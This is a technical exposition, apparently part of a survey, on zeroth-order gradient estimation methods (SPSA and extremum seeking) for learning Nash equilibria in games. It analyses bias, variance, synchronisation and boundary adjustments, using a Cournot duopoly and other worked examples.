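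In an online appendix, Hansen and colleagues explain the two extremes with a firm that regresses its demand on its own past prices. Demand falls by β for each unit increase in the firm's own price and rises by γ for each unit increase in its rival's. If the two firms' past prices are perfectly correlated, the firm estimates a slope of β − γ, underestimates how many customers it would lose by raising its price, and charges the joint-monopoly price. If they are uncorrelated, it estimates β correctly, and the long-run price is the Nash price. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain where the correlation comes from, which their simulations address.

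Deliberate randomness broke the correlation in Hansen and colleagues' simulations. When firms chose a random price in 1% of periods and the best-performing price otherwise, the median price was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. But the randomness has to continue. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), firms experiment independently only at the start, then repeatedly re-estimate demand and reset their prices. During this second phase, their prices become correlated and rise above the competitive level. SPSA players avoid this problem because they toss new coins for every estimate, as long as the coins are separate. Their pivots may still move together, but this does no harm because each estimate measures changes around the current pivots.

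### Distinct frequencies in extremum seeking

The same problem arises in extremum seeking, a method from control engineering that uses no random numbers. Each player adds a small sine wave to their action and multiplies the resulting payoff by the same wave. The average product is proportional to the payoff gradient, for the same reason that one-measurement estimates work. Frihauf, Krstic and Basar (2012), in *Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Noncooperative Games*, applied the method to players who measure only their own payoffs and proved that it converges from starting points near an equilibrium.

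Rodrigues, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Event-Triggered Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Noncooperative Games*, write out the whole estimate for quadratic payoffs. If player i's wave has amplitude a_i and frequency ω_i, the cross-gradient with respect to player j's action enters as

c_ij(a_j/a_i) cos[(ω_i − ω_j)t].

The cosine averages to zero over time when the frequencies differ. If two waves have the same frequency and phase, the cosine is always 1 and the cross-gradient remains in full, as it does with identical signs. Two waves with the same frequency but a phase difference of φ act like signs with correlation cos φ.

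Rodrigues and colleagues therefore require all the frequencies to be different. They also exclude any frequency that is the average, sum or difference of two others, or that equals one frequency plus twice another. For example, three players could not use frequencies in the ratio 1:2:3. The players need some way to choose frequencies that do not clash, which becomes harder as the number of players grows. Independent coin tosses separate the players' effects without this coordination.

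The effects of other players' perturbations average out only if each player's random signs stay private. In *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, Tang, Javed and colleagues (2025) study a player who knows another's exploration signal and adds it to their own action. Suppose firm 2 in the duopoly knows firm 1's signs and adds half of each of firm 1's trial moves to its own. Firm 1's average estimate becomes 12 − 2.5x_1 − x_2, while firm 2's is still correct. Firm 1 settles at an output of 3 and firm 2 at 4.5. Firm 1's payoff falls from 16 to 13.5, and firm 2's rises from 16 to 20.25.

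### Two evaluations when opponents keep moving

The two-sided estimate above assumed that everyone's plus and minus rounds coincide. Bravo and colleagues argue that without this coordination players cannot use two evaluations at all. By the time player i takes a second measurement, the opponents have made their own trial moves, so player i is comparing values of two different functions. They therefore estimate each gradient from a single payoff. A reviewer of their paper similarly argued that a player controls only their own action, and so cannot guarantee sampling several nearby points in the space of all players' actions.

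The payoff function changes between the two measurements, but this ruins the estimate only if the change is large compared with δ. The size of the change depends on what the opponents do in the meantime.

The problem does not arise when rounds are synchronised. The players only have to agree which rounds form a pair. Each can take the plus and minus rounds in either order, because swapping them gives the same result as drawing the opposite signs. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Convergence Rate of Learning a Strongly Variationally Stable Equilibrium*, rely on a similar agreement. In their two-point scheme, all players make Gaussian trial moves, and each also observes the payoff with everyone at their pivots.

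Now suppose the opponents keep their pivots fixed but draw new signs for every round, without regard to player i's pairs. Let Δ'_j be opponent j's sign during player i's first measurement and Δ''_j the sign during the second. To first order, the estimate is

v_i + Σ_{j≠i} c_ijΔ_i(Δ'_j − Δ''_j)/2.

The opponents' moves and the denominator are both proportional to δ, so δ cancels. The fraction (Δ'_j − Δ''_j)/2 is −1, 0 or 1, so the error from each opponent is never larger than in the synchronised case, and half the time it is zero. This error also averages to zero, because the opponents' signs are independent of Δ_i.

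For firm 1 in the duopoly, again at pivots of 3 and 4 with δ = 0.5, the four combinations of firm 2's signs give estimates of −1, 1.5, 2.5 and 5. Their average is 2, which is correct. If both firms reduce δ to 0.05, the estimates stay between −1 and 5, whereas one-measurement estimates grow from around 30 in size to around 300. Two evaluations are therefore useful here even though firm 2 has moved between them. (Measurement noise is a separate matter, since every version of the estimate divides it by δ.)

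This cancellation requires the opponents' trial moves to shrink along with player i's. If firm 2 kept making trial moves of 0.5 while firm 1 reduced its own to 0.05, firm 2's moves could shift firm 1's estimate by 30 in either direction. Light and Wang make a matching assumption that the ratios between the sizes of different sellers' trial moves stay bounded and tend to 1.

In practice, the opponents may also update their pivots between player i's two measurements. If opponent j's pivot moves by m_j, the estimate changes by about c_ij m_j/(2δ) in size. In the duopoly, if firm 2's pivot rises from 4 to 4.1, firm 1's estimate shifts by about 0.3 when δ = 0.5, which is minor, but by about 15 when δ = 0.01. The difference quotient stays bounded as long as the pivots move by no more than a fixed multiple of δ, and the error tends to zero if the moves shrink faster than δ.

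Standard schedules achieve this. An opponent's pivot moves by the step size times the gradient estimate. With step sizes of 1/n, query radii δ = n^(−1/3) and bounded estimates, the ratio of this movement to δ falls like n^(−2/3). If the opponents use one-measurement estimates or have noisy payoffs, their steps are larger by a factor of about 1/δ, and the ratio typically falls like n^(−1/3).

The average error is usually smaller still, because any part of an opponent's movement that is unrelated to player i's signs Δ_i averages out when player i multiplies by them. A small related part remains, since an opponent who updates between the two measurements may be reacting to a payoff that player i's first trial move changed. To leading order, the resulting bias is proportional to the opponent's step size, so it also vanishes as steps shrink.

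The objection of Bravo and colleagues is therefore decisive when opponents can change their actions by amounts that are large relative to δ, but it is too strong when every player runs SPSA with suitable schedules. Their one-measurement estimate is simpler, since players don't need to pair rounds and so make no comparison that a change between rounds could corrupt.

### Taking turns

Players could avoid one another's trial moves by taking turns. One player raises and then lowers one coordinate while everyone else stays still, and the process repeats for the next coordinate. A full set of two-sided finite differences takes 2d rounds, where d is now the number of coordinates across all players, so the duopoly needs four rounds.

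When players take turns, the number of rounds needed rises quickly with the size of the game. If 20 firms each choose outputs for 5 markets, one set of estimates takes 200 rounds. Using random signs within each firm's turn would reduce this to 40. If all the firms perturb at once, they need two rounds. Taking turns also requires more coordination than synchronised SPSA, because players have to know whose turn it is and change nothing until their own turn.

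### A synchronised scheme without information exchange

*Efficient Distributed Learning in Stochastic Non-cooperative Games without Information Exchange* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) uses the synchronised two-sided estimate with noisy payoffs. At stage n, the players keep their pivots fixed for ℓ_n pairs of plays. For each pair, they draw new signs, all play the pivot plus the trial move, and then all play the pivot minus the trial move. At the end of the stage, each player averages their ℓ_n estimates and updates their pivot once.

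The update uses mirror descent, a family of gradient methods whose distance measure can be chosen to suit the action set. With ordinary distance, which Li and colleagues use as their standard example, the update reduces to gradient play with estimated gradients. They require all entries of the joint perturbation vector to be independent, which extends Spall's condition on one decision-maker's signs to the signs of all players.

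Players in this scheme never exchange actions, payoffs or gradients, which is what "without information exchange" means in the title. But they must share a timetable, so that everyone knows when a stage begins, how many pairs it contains and which plays form each pair. Li and colleagues leave unsynchronised updates to future work, as Bravo and colleagues do for their own method.

Li and colleagues' convergence theorem uses step sizes proportional to 1/n, a number of pairs proportional to n^p, and query radii proportional to n^(−(p+1)/4). If the constant in the step size is large enough, the squared error after n stages is of order n^(−(p+1)/2) for p between 0 and 1, and of order 1/n for larger p. They describe this as a result for strictly monotone games, but the theorem assumes strong monotonicity.

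With p = 0, every stage has the same number of plays and the squared error falls like n^(−1/2). Li and colleagues contrast this with the n^(−1/3) that Bravo and colleagues proved for one-measurement estimates, and attribute the improvement to better control of bias and variance. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour report that later analyses improved the one-measurement rate to n^(−1/2) as well, so the two methods no longer differ in this rate.

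The faster rates for larger p come from counting stages instead of games. The total number of games T after n stages grows like n^(p+1), so an error of order n^(−(p+1)/2) is of order T^(−1/2) for every p from 0 to 1. Averaging more pairs per stage therefore does not improve the rate per game in this range. With p above 1 it makes the rate worse, because the error is then of order T^(−1/(p+1)).

Li and colleagues also simulated a Cournot game with 20 firms and 5 markets. Their method converged faster than the one-measurement method, and faster with p = 1 than with p = 0. But if the first stage uses one pair, 100 stages take 200 plays when p = 0 and 10,100 when p = 1.

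## Bias: how far the average estimate lies from the true gradient

Independent signs remove the cross-gradients from a player's average estimate. The remaining bias comes from curvature, which the first-order approximations above left out, and to leading order it depends on the third derivatives of the payoff.

### The bias formula

Number the coordinates of all the players' actions in one list, and write ∂_k for the derivative with respect to coordinate k, which belongs to player i. When player i subtracts the payoff at X − δΔ from the payoff at X + δΔ, the even-order terms of the Taylor expansion cancel, because they are the same at both points. Dividing by 2δ then leaves

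Σ_l ∂_l u_i Δ_l + (δ²/6) Σ_{l,m,p} ∂_l∂_m∂_p u_i Δ_lΔ_mΔ_p,

plus terms of order δ⁴ if the payoff is smooth enough. As before, the player divides by Δ_k, or equivalently multiplies by it, and the single sum averages to ∂_k u_i. In the triple sum, the product Δ_kΔ_lΔ_mΔ_p averages to zero unless its four signs pair off. They do so when l, m and p all equal k. They also do so when one of the three equals k and the other two equal each other, which can happen in three ways for every other coordinate. To leading order the bias is therefore

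(δ²/6)[∂_k³u_i + 3 Σ_{l≠k} ∂_l²∂_k u_i],

where l runs over all other coordinates of all players.

The third and higher derivatives of a quadratic payoff, like those of the duopoly and the two-good firm, are zero, so the gradient estimate has exactly zero bias for any query radius.

For a single player with the payoff −x⁴, the third derivative is −24x and the bias is −4δ²x. At x = 0.1 the true gradient is −0.004, but with δ = 0.5 the average estimate is −0.104. The bias here points toward the maximum at x = 0 and is zero there. It is also zero at the maximum of any other payoff that is symmetric around its maximum. *Global Convergence and Acceleration for Single Observation Gradient Free Optimization* (Lauand and Meyn, 2025) uses an asymmetric test function so that the bias shows.

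Coordinate-wise two-sided differences would have only the ∂_k³u_i term. The mixed terms arise because all the other coordinates move at the same time, and they can add up when there are many players. If N firms compete in a Cournot market where the price is a quadratic function of total output with second derivative c, the formula gives a bias of Ncδ²/2 for every firm, which is cδ² with two firms and 10cδ² with twenty. When c is positive, the average price over the firms' trial moves is higher than the price at their pivots, so each firm overestimates the gain from expanding.

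### One bias for all three estimates

The two-sided, one-sided and one-measurement estimates have the same average. Let A be the average of the one-measurement estimate without noise, u_i(X + δΔ)/(δΔ_k). Since Δ and −Δ are equally likely, reversing every sign does not change this average, so u_i(X − δΔ)/(−δΔ_k) also averages to A. The two-sided estimate is half the sum of these two quantities, so its average is A. The one-sided estimate equals the one-measurement estimate minus u_i(X)/(δΔ_k), and the subtracted term averages to zero because u_i(X) does not depend on the signs. Payoff noise does not change these averages if its mean is zero for every choice of signs.

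The proof uses no Taylor expansion, so it holds for any query radius and even for payoffs without derivatives. It also does not need independent signs, so duopolists with correlated signs move toward the same wrong outputs whichever of the three estimates they use.

Ordinary one-sided finite differences always move in the same direction, so they have a bias of (δ/2)∂_k²u_i to leading order, which does not vanish for quadratic payoffs. When firm 1 compared outputs of 3 and 3.5 with its rival fixed at 4, it estimated a slope of 1.5 instead of 2. Comparing 3 with 2.5 gives an estimate of 2.5. A firm that tosses a coin to choose between these comparisons gets the correct slope of 2 on average, with the same number of evaluations.

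*Generalized Simultaneous Perturbation-based Gradient Search with Reduced Estimator Bias* (Pachal, Bhatnagar and Prashanth, 2022) gives a bias of order δ for one-sided SPSA and δ² for the two-sided form. The order-δ figure is only an upper bound. A single one-sided estimate contains an error of order δ, but with random signs and a smooth payoff that error averages to zero. The textbook *Gradient-based algorithms for zeroth-order optimization* (Prashanth and Bhatnagar, 2024) also leaves a remainder of order δ in its expansion of the one-measurement estimate, before averaging over the signs.

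### The smoothed payoff

There is another way to describe the average estimate, which explains where the factor of 3 in the bias formula comes from. Suppose each player's action is a single number. Averaging over player i's own sign gives

[u_i(x_i + δ, …) − u_i(x_i − δ, …)]/(2δ),

with the other players at their pivots plus or minus δ. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this is the average of the payoff gradient over all own actions between x_i − δ and x_i + δ. The player's estimate therefore averages to the exact derivative of a smoothed payoff, in which the player's own action varies uniformly over an interval while every other action takes one of the interval's two endpoints. A uniform variable on [−1, 1] has variance 1/3 and a random sign has variance 1, so curvature in another player's action counts three times as much.

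Bravo and colleagues prove the corresponding result for actions with several coordinates when players draw directions from spheres. Their smoothed payoff is the average of

u_i(x_i + δw_i; x_{−i} + δz_{−i}),

where w_i is uniform over the unit ball, each other player's z_j is uniform over the unit sphere, and x_{−i} denotes everyone else's actions. Stokes' theorem, which relates an integral over a surface to one over the region inside it, takes the place of the fundamental theorem of calculus. It turns player i's sphere into a ball because player i is estimating a derivative in those coordinates. The other players' actions stay on their spheres.

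If player j's action has d_j coordinates, the squared entries of z_j average 1/d_j, and those of w_i average 1/(d_i + 2). In the sphere version, the bias in coordinate k is therefore δ²/2 times a weighted sum of the derivatives ∂_l²∂_k u_i, with weight 1/(d_i + 2) on player i's own coordinates and 1/d_j on each other player j's. When every player has one coordinate, this is the same as the formula for signs.

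Drusvyatskiy and colleagues treat the learning process as play in a slightly different game, one with the smoothed payoffs. The players' estimates are biased for the original game but unbiased for the smoothed game. The players are therefore running ordinary gradient play with noisy gradients in the smoothed game, and existing theorems apply as long as that game is well behaved.

Drusvyatskiy and colleagues show that the smoothed game is strongly monotone for small δ if the original game is. They assume that each payoff gradient is Lipschitz with constant β, meaning it changes by at most β times the distance between two profiles. The smoothed gradients then have the same property, and with n players the gradients of the original and smoothed games differ by at most βδn at any profile. They also assume that the derivatives of the payoff gradients are Lipschitz with constant L, and that the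 original game is strongly monotone with constant ν. If δ is at most cν/(Ln^{3/2}) for some c between 0 and 1, the smoothed game is strongly monotone with constant (1 − c)ν. Its equilibrium is close to the original one, and the distance between them affects the rates of convergence.

The limit on δ is needed only when there are several players. With one player, the smoothed gradient is an average of shifted copies of the true gradient. Each copy satisfies the strong monotonicity inequality, so the average does too. In a game, each player's smoothed gradient averages over a different distribution, with a ball for that player's own action and spheres for the others' actions, so this argument no longer works.

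With sign vectors, the same mismatch can occur within one player's action. The estimate for each coordinate smooths the payoff over an interval in that coordinate but only over endpoints in the player's other coordinates, so different entries come from different smoothed payoffs. Interpreting the average estimate as the exact gradient of one smoothed payoff per player therefore requires perturbations drawn from spheres, unless each action is a single number.

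### Why some bounds are of order δ and others of order δ²

Spall describes the two-sided estimate as almost unbiased, with a bias proportional to δ², for payoffs that are several times differentiable. Bravo and colleagues state a bias of order δ for their one-measurement estimate. The orders differ because the two analyses make different assumptions about the payoffs. The number of measurements cannot explain the difference, since both estimates have the same average.

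Bravo and colleagues assume only that payoff gradients are Lipschitz. With N players, every point in the smoothing average lies within δ√N of the pivots, so the average gradient differs from the true one by at most a constant times δ√N. No better order is possible in general for such payoffs. Suppose a firm whose output exceeds 4 pays an overtime cost equal to half the square of the excess. This cost has a Lipschitz derivative, but its second derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at an output of 4. A firm whose pivot is 4 pays δ²/2 for overtime at the higher trial point and nothing at the lower one. The true marginal cost of overtime at 4 is zero, so the firm's estimate of its payoff's slope is too low by δ/4 on average.

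The bias falls to order δ² if the derivatives of the payoff gradient are also Lipschitz, a condition that does not require a third derivative to exist everywhere. Each perturbation is as likely as its opposite, so the first-order changes in the gradient cancel in pairs, leaving a second-order remainder. Lauand and Meyn prove a bound of this order for one-measurement SPSA with a single decision-maker, assuming that the objective has Lipschitz first and second derivatives and that the perturbations have zero third moments.

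Drusvyatskiy and colleagues also assume that the derivatives of the payoff gradients are Lipschitz, but they use this to keep the smoothed game strongly monotone. Their bound of βδn on the change in the game gradient uses only the weaker condition that the gradients themselves are Lipschitz. Their stronger assumption implies that the change is of order δ².

### What other players' exploration does to the game

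Because the mixed terms in the bias come partly from other players, one player's exploration can shift what another player learns. Take the payoffs

u_1 = −x_1²/2 + x_1x_2² and u_2 = −x_2²/2.

The payoff gradients are −x_1 + x_2² for player 1 and −x_2 for player 2, so the only equilibrium is at (0, 0). Player 2's estimates are unbiased, and with suitable steps player 2's pivot settles at 0. But player 2 keeps playing δ or −δ, so x_2² is always δ². Player 1's average estimate is then −x_1 + δ², which is zero at x_1 = δ², so player 1's pivot settles there instead of at 0.

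Player 1 cannot correct this shift by making smaller trial moves, because it depends on player 2's δ. The action δ² is player 1's best action against an opponent who is always at δ or −δ, so it is biased only relative to the game in which player 2 stays at the pivot. With δ = 0.1 the shift is 0.01, and it would be 0.1 if ten opponents each entered player 1's payoff in the same way.

Exploration can also destroy a game's potential, which is a useful property. Bravo and colleagues define a potential as a single function f whose derivative with respect to each player's action is that player's payoff gradient. In a game with a potential, the game gradient is the ordinary gradient of f, so gradient play climbs f. In the simplest such games, all players have the same payoff, and that payoff is the potential.

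Suppose two players share the payoff x_1³x_2. (It is not concave, but it keeps the calculation short.) The true gradient is (3x_1²x_2, x_1³). The players' average estimates are

(3x_1² + δ²)x_2 and x_1³ + 3δ²x_1,

and these are exact, because the payoff has no fifth derivatives. If they formed the gradient of some function, the derivative of player 1's estimate with respect to x_2 would equal the derivative of player 2's estimate with respect to x_1. But one is 3x_1² + δ² and the other is 3x_1² + 3δ². The difference of 2δ² means that no such function exists, so the players are not climbing any common payoff on average.

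This happens because the players start with the same payoff but smooth it differently when they explore. Player 1 averages x_1³ over an interval and gets x_1³ + δ²x_1, while Player 2 averages it over the endpoints and gets x_1³ + 3δ²x_1. The difference disappears as δ goes to zero, but at any fixed δ, a proof that relies on a rising potential needs an additional argument.

Gaussian trial moves avoid this problem. If every player multiplies the payoff by their own Gaussian direction and divides by δ, the average is the exact derivative of the payoff smoothed over everyone's Gaussian moves, so all players use the same smoothing distribution. In the example, smoothing would turn x_1³ into x_1³ + 3δ²x_1 for both players, so they would still share the same payoff. By the argument for a single decision-maker, Gaussian smoothing also preserves strong monotonicity for any δ. However, Gaussian moves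 can be arbitrarily large, so the payoffs must be defined and strongly monotone for all actions. They also triple the coefficient of ∂_k³u_i in the bias.

### Pivots near the boundary

So far, players have been free to move in any direction. A firm that is already producing at capacity cannot try a larger output, and a trial move from a pivot close to the boundary may also be impossible. Bravo and colleagues handle this by pulling pivots inward before adding the trial move. Each player fixes a point p_i and a radius r_i such that the ball of radius r_i around p_i lies inside the action set. The player then plays

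x_i − (δ/r_i)(x_i − p_i) + δz_i.

This point lies on the line segment between x_i and p_i + r_iz_i, both of which are feasible, so it is feasible too as long as δ is less than r_i. (If the action set has no interior, as when budget shares must add up to one, the player draws z_i from the directions that stay within the set's own plane.)

The estimate now averages to the gradient of the smoothed payoff at the shifted pivots, but the update applies it to the original pivots. This mismatch is a second source of bias, generally of order δ even when payoffs are quadratic.

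If firm 1 in the duopoly can produce at most 3 units, the equilibrium is (3, 4.5). Suppose firm 2 can produce up to 9, and both firms use the midpoints of their ranges, 1.5 and 4.5, as p_i. With δ = 0.5 and pivots at equilibrium, firm 1's pivot moves inward to 2.5 and firm 2's stays at 4.5. Firm 1's average gradient estimate is 2.5 instead of the true 1.5, which does no harm because firm 1 is already at capacity. Firm 2's average estimate is 0.5 instead of 0, so it expands. Eventually firm 1 produces either 2 or 3, for an average of 2.5, and firm 2's average output settles at 4.75, the best response to 2.5.

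The adjustment does less harm at an interior equilibrium. If both firms have capacity for 12 and use 6 as p_i, their average outputs still settle at 4. Only their pivots are wrong, settling at about 3.82 because the adjustment then raises each firm's average output to 4.

Drusvyatskiy and colleagues instead shrink each action set by a factor of 1 − δ toward an interior point and keep the pivots inside the smaller set. This leaves enough room for the trial moves if the original set contains a ball of radius 1 around that point. For a ball of radius r, the factor should be 1 − δ/r. Pivots inside the smaller set need no adjustment, so the estimates have only the smoothing bias. The boundary effect now comes from the smaller action set. With the factor 1 − δ/r, firm 1's pivot cannot exceed 2.5, and firm 2 again settles at 4.75.

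### Reducing the bias with more evaluations

The simplest way to reduce the bias is to shrink δ. Halving δ divides the smoothing bias by four and the boundary bias by two, but makes the estimates noisier. An alternative is to keep δ fixed and combine more evaluations so that higher-order terms cancel.

Pachal and colleagues do this for a single decision-maker. They write the derivative as a power series in differences between payoffs at the pivot plus 0, 1, 2, … times the trial move δΔ, and cut the series off after k terms. This takes k + 1 evaluations, and they bound the bias by a constant times δ^k if the payoff has a bounded derivative of order k + 1. With three evaluations, the estimate is

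[4y(x + δΔ) − 3y(x) − y(x + 2δΔ)]/(2δΔ_k).

They also construct balanced versions, which use pairs of opposite points. The version with four evaluations is

[27(y(x + δΔ) − y(x − δΔ)) − (y(x + 3δΔ) − y(x − 3δΔ))]/(48δΔ_k),

and its bias is of order δ⁴.

Random signs make the even-order terms average to zero, which the bounds for the unbalanced versions do not fully take into account. Using an extra evaluation to cancel one of these terms therefore does not improve the order of the bias. The three-evaluation estimate cancels the second-order term but leaves a third-order one. Its leading bias is −(δ²/3)[∂_k³f + 3 Σ_{l≠k} ∂_l²∂_k f], which is twice as large as that of Spall's two-sided estimate and has the opposite sign.

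The table compares the estimates for symmetric signs. The last column gives the noise variance in one entry of the estimate, multiplied by δ², when each evaluation has independent noise with variance 1. This variance follows from the squares of the weights.

| Estimate | Evaluations | Order of bias | Noise variance × δ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided | 2 | δ² | 0.5 |
| One-sided | 2 | δ² | 2 |
| Three-evaluation | 3 | δ² | 6.5 |
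| Four-evaluation, unbalanced | 4 | δ⁴ | 14.7 |
| Four-evaluation, balanced | 4 | δ⁴ | 0.63 |
| Five-evaluation, unbalanced | 5 | δ⁴ | 31.2 |

The balanced four-evaluation estimate is the best of the new ones. Its noise variance is only slightly higher than that of a single two-sided estimate, but a player could use the same four evaluations to average two separate two-sided estimates, which would reduce the variance to 0.25. The balanced estimate's lower bias outweighs its higher variance when δ is large and noise is small.

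Pachal and colleagues' simulations fit this. They compared methods using the same total number of evaluations and very little noise, and measured the final squared distance from the optimum as a share of the initial one. On a quadratic function with five variables, where there is no bias to remove, the balanced four-evaluation estimate left an error of 0.00104, against 0.00083 for the two-sided estimate. On the Rastrigin function, a bowl covered in ripples, the balanced estimate left an error of about 10⁻⁹, against 0.056 for the two-sided estimate. Its advantage shrank with dimension, and with 100 variables the errors were 0.020 and 0.056 respectively. Lower bias may not account for the whole difference, because the Rastrigin function has many local optima and trial moves three times as long can also change which one the method finds.

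In a game, these higher-order combinations work fully only if all players coordinate. Without coordination, they can correct for the curvature in a player's own action but not for the other players' exploration. In the earlier example, player 1's payoff is −x_1²/2 + x_1x_2². If both players use the same multiples of their trial moves in the same rounds, the balanced four-evaluation estimate removes the bias and player 1 learns to play 0. If player 2 instead plays δ or −δ in every round, x_2² is δ² in all four of player 1's evaluations. No weighting of those evaluations can recover the payoff at x_2 = 0, so player 1 still learns to play δ².

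A single decision-maker can remove the bias entirely. Ma and Huang (2025), in *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization*, choose a sequence of query radii μ_1, μ_2, … that shrinks to zero. The derivative along a given direction equals the one-sided slope measured with μ_1, plus an infinite series of corrections, the n-th being the change in slope from μ_n to μ_{n+1}. Their method picks one correction at random, the n-th with probability p_n, divides it by p_n, and adds it to the first slope. The average of this estimate is the exact derivative if the gradient is Lipschitz, the function has continuous second derivatives and the radii have a finite sum.

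The basic version uses four function evaluations. Ma and Huang also give versions that use fewer, down to one. They prove that the single-evaluation version has infinite variance if, at some point, the function is nonzero and curves upward in every direction. With two or more evaluations, a suitable choice of radii and probabilities keeps the variance finite.

These results assume exact evaluations, and Ma and Huang warn that small radii amplify noise. With independent noise of constant variance, the n-th correction contributes at least a constant times 1/(p_nμ_{n+1}²) to the variance. These contributions grow without limit, so their sum is infinite. Other players' trial moves have the same effect on a player with a nonzero cross-gradient if the others explore independently with a fixed query radius while the player's own radius is sometimes tiny.

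## Variance: how much a single estimate scatters

The two-sided, one-sided and one-measurement estimates have the same average, but individual estimates can scatter around it by very different amounts. Players update after every estimate or every few estimates, so this scatter affects how far their pivots wander and how small their steps must be.

### The variance of each form

The formulas below come from a direct calculation for independent sign vectors, and are not a published theorem. Number the coordinates of all players' actions in one list, as for the bias. Let u be player i's payoff at the pivots and g_l its derivative with respect to coordinate l. If l belongs to player i, g_l is an entry of the payoff gradient, and otherwise it is a cross-gradient. Suppose each evaluation carries independent noise with variance s². To first order, the two-sided estimate of g_k is

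g_k + Σ_{l≠k} g_lΔ_lΔ_k + (ε₊ − ε₋)Δ_k/(2δ),

where ε₊ and ε₋ are the noise in the two payoffs. The products Δ_lΔ_k each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated for different l, and the noise adds the same variance as in an ordinary two-sided slope. The variance of the two-sided estimate is therefore

Σ_{l≠k} g_l² + s²/(2δ²).

The one-sided estimate divides by δ instead of 2δ, which makes the noise term four times as large:

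Σ_{l≠k} g_l² + 2s²/δ².

Curvature adds a term of order δ² to the variance of the one-sided estimate, but not to that of the two-sided estimate, where the second-order terms cancel.

The one-measurement estimate also contains the uncancelled payoff term uΔ_k/δ, which has variance u²/δ². For small δ, the total is roughly

(u² + s²)/δ².

The table shows firm 1's estimates in the duopoly when both pivots are at the equilibrium output of 4, with δ = 0.5 and no payoff noise. In the two-sided column, both firms play their plus and minus rounds together.

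| Signs (firm 1, firm 2) | Payoff at the trial point | One-measurement | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 13.5 | 27 | −5 | −4 |
| (+1, −1) | 18 | 36 | 4 | 4 |
| (−1, +1) | 14 | −28 | 4 | 4 |
| (−1, −1) | 17.5 | −35 | −3 | −4 |
| Average | 15.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | | 1,008.5 | 16.5 | 16 |

All three columns average to the true payoff gradient, which is 0. But with a step size of 0.1, a one-measurement estimate could move firm 1's pivot to somewhere between 0.5 and 7.6, while a two-sided estimate would move it to 3.6 or 4.4. The rough formula for the one-measurement variance gives 16²/0.25 = 1,024, which differs slightly from 1,008.5 because the formula leaves out terms that do not grow as δ shrinks.

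If the firms reduce δ to 0.05, the one-measurement variance rises to about 102,384, while the two-sided variance stays at 16. With payoff noise, however, the two-sided variance also grows as δ shrinks. For s² = 1, it rises from 18 at δ = 0.5 to 216 at δ = 0.05.

### Why the scatter remains at equilibrium

At the two-good firm's maximum, which is also at (4, 4), every term in the sum Σ g_l² is zero. Without noise, each of the firm's two-sided estimates there is exactly 0. In the duopoly at the same point, firm 1's cross-gradient of −4 contributes 16 to the variance. A Nash equilibrium does not restrict the cross-gradients, so this part of the variance generally remains however close the pivots are to the equilibrium.

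The difference matters even when payoffs are exact. Suppose the two-good firm uses two-sided estimates with a fixed step size of 0.1, and define each output's error as the output minus 4. When the firm's two signs match, the update multiplies the sum of the errors by 0.4 and leaves their difference unchanged. When the signs differ, it multiplies the difference by 0.8 and leaves the sum unchanged. Both outputs therefore converge to 4.

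The duopolists' outputs become equal but keep fluctuating, because the product Δ_1Δ_2 enters both firms' estimates and makes both firms overestimate or underestimate their gradients at the same time. With the same step size of 0.1, their common error e becomes 0.7e − 0.1(4 + e) or 0.7e + 0.1(4 + e), with equal probability. Squaring and averaging shows that the variance V of this error converges to the solution of V = 0.5V + 0.16, which is 0.32. Each pivot therefore keeps moving around 4 with a standard deviation of about 0.57, even though the only randomness comes from the firms' own coin tosses. To converge, the firms have to shrink their steps or average more and more estimates.

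The scatter vanishes at some equilibria. If all players share one payoff, each cross-gradient equals another player's payoff gradient, which is zero at an interior equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, each cross-gradient is the negative of the opponent's payoff gradient, so it is also zero there. A potential alone does not guarantee that the scatter vanishes. The two-good firm's payoff is a potential for the duopoly, because its gradient is the duopoly's game gradient, but the duopolists' estimates still scatter.

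The scatter also depends on when rivals draw their random signs. If firm 2 keeps its pivot at 4 but draws a new sign for each of firm 1's two rounds, the variance of firm 1's two-sided estimate falls from 16 to 8.125, because firm 2's effect almost disappears half the time.

### More players and more dimensions

If player i's action has d_i coordinates, adding up the two-sided variances of all the entries gives

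(d_i − 1)‖v_i‖² + d_i‖c_i‖² + d_is²/(2δ²),

where c_i is the vector of all player i's cross-gradients. At an interior equilibrium without noise, only d_i‖c_i‖² remains. If each of N players has d coordinates and no single cross-gradient exceeds a fixed size, c_i has (N − 1)d entries, so the variance is at most of order Nd². The one-measurement variance, summed in the same way, is about d(u² + s²)/δ².

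These orders agree with a lemma of Tatarenko and Kamgarpour for players with exact payoffs. As the query radius goes to zero, the lemma bounds the variance of each player's estimate by a constant times d/δ² with one measurement and a constant times Nd² with two. For the Gaussian trial moves in their one-sided estimate, the same calculation gives d_i + 1 in place of d_i − 1, which makes no difference at an interior equilibrium, where v_i is zero. The formula also shows that the two-point variance vanishes at equilibrium only if the cross-gradients are zero, which the lemma cannot show because it gives only an upper bound.

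A second measurement is taken mainly to lower the variance. *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in Non-Monotone Games with Quadratic Costs* (2025) uses two-point queries to obtain unbiased estimates with a suitably bounded second moment. Lower variance also allows faster convergence. When players' constraints are separate, *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) gives best rates of order 1/√t with one-point feedback and 1/t with two-point feedback.

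The two-sided estimate's advantage over the one-measurement estimate can shrink as players are added, however. Suppose N firms compete in a market that grows with N, so that each still produces 4 and earns 16 at equilibrium. Each firm has N − 1 cross-gradients of −4, so its two-sided variance is 16(N − 1). With δ = 0.5, going from 2 firms to 20 raises the two-sided variance from 16 to 304 and the one-measurement variance from about 1,009 to about 1,301. The ratio of the one-measurement variance to the two-sided variance falls from 63 to about 4. Smaller trial moves would raise it again if payoff noise is low.

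In a market of fixed size, each firm's output and cross-gradients shrink as more firms enter. But the standard deviation of its two-sided estimate at equilibrium is √(N − 1) times its output, so the scatter grows relative to that output.

Actions with many coordinates add scatter because a single payoff combines the effects of all the coordinates. A firm that competes with 19 rivals in 5 separate markets has 95 cross-gradients, and all of them add scatter to its estimate for each market. If the firm can see its profit in each market separately, it can estimate each derivative from that market's profit alone, so that only 19 cross-gradients affect each estimate.

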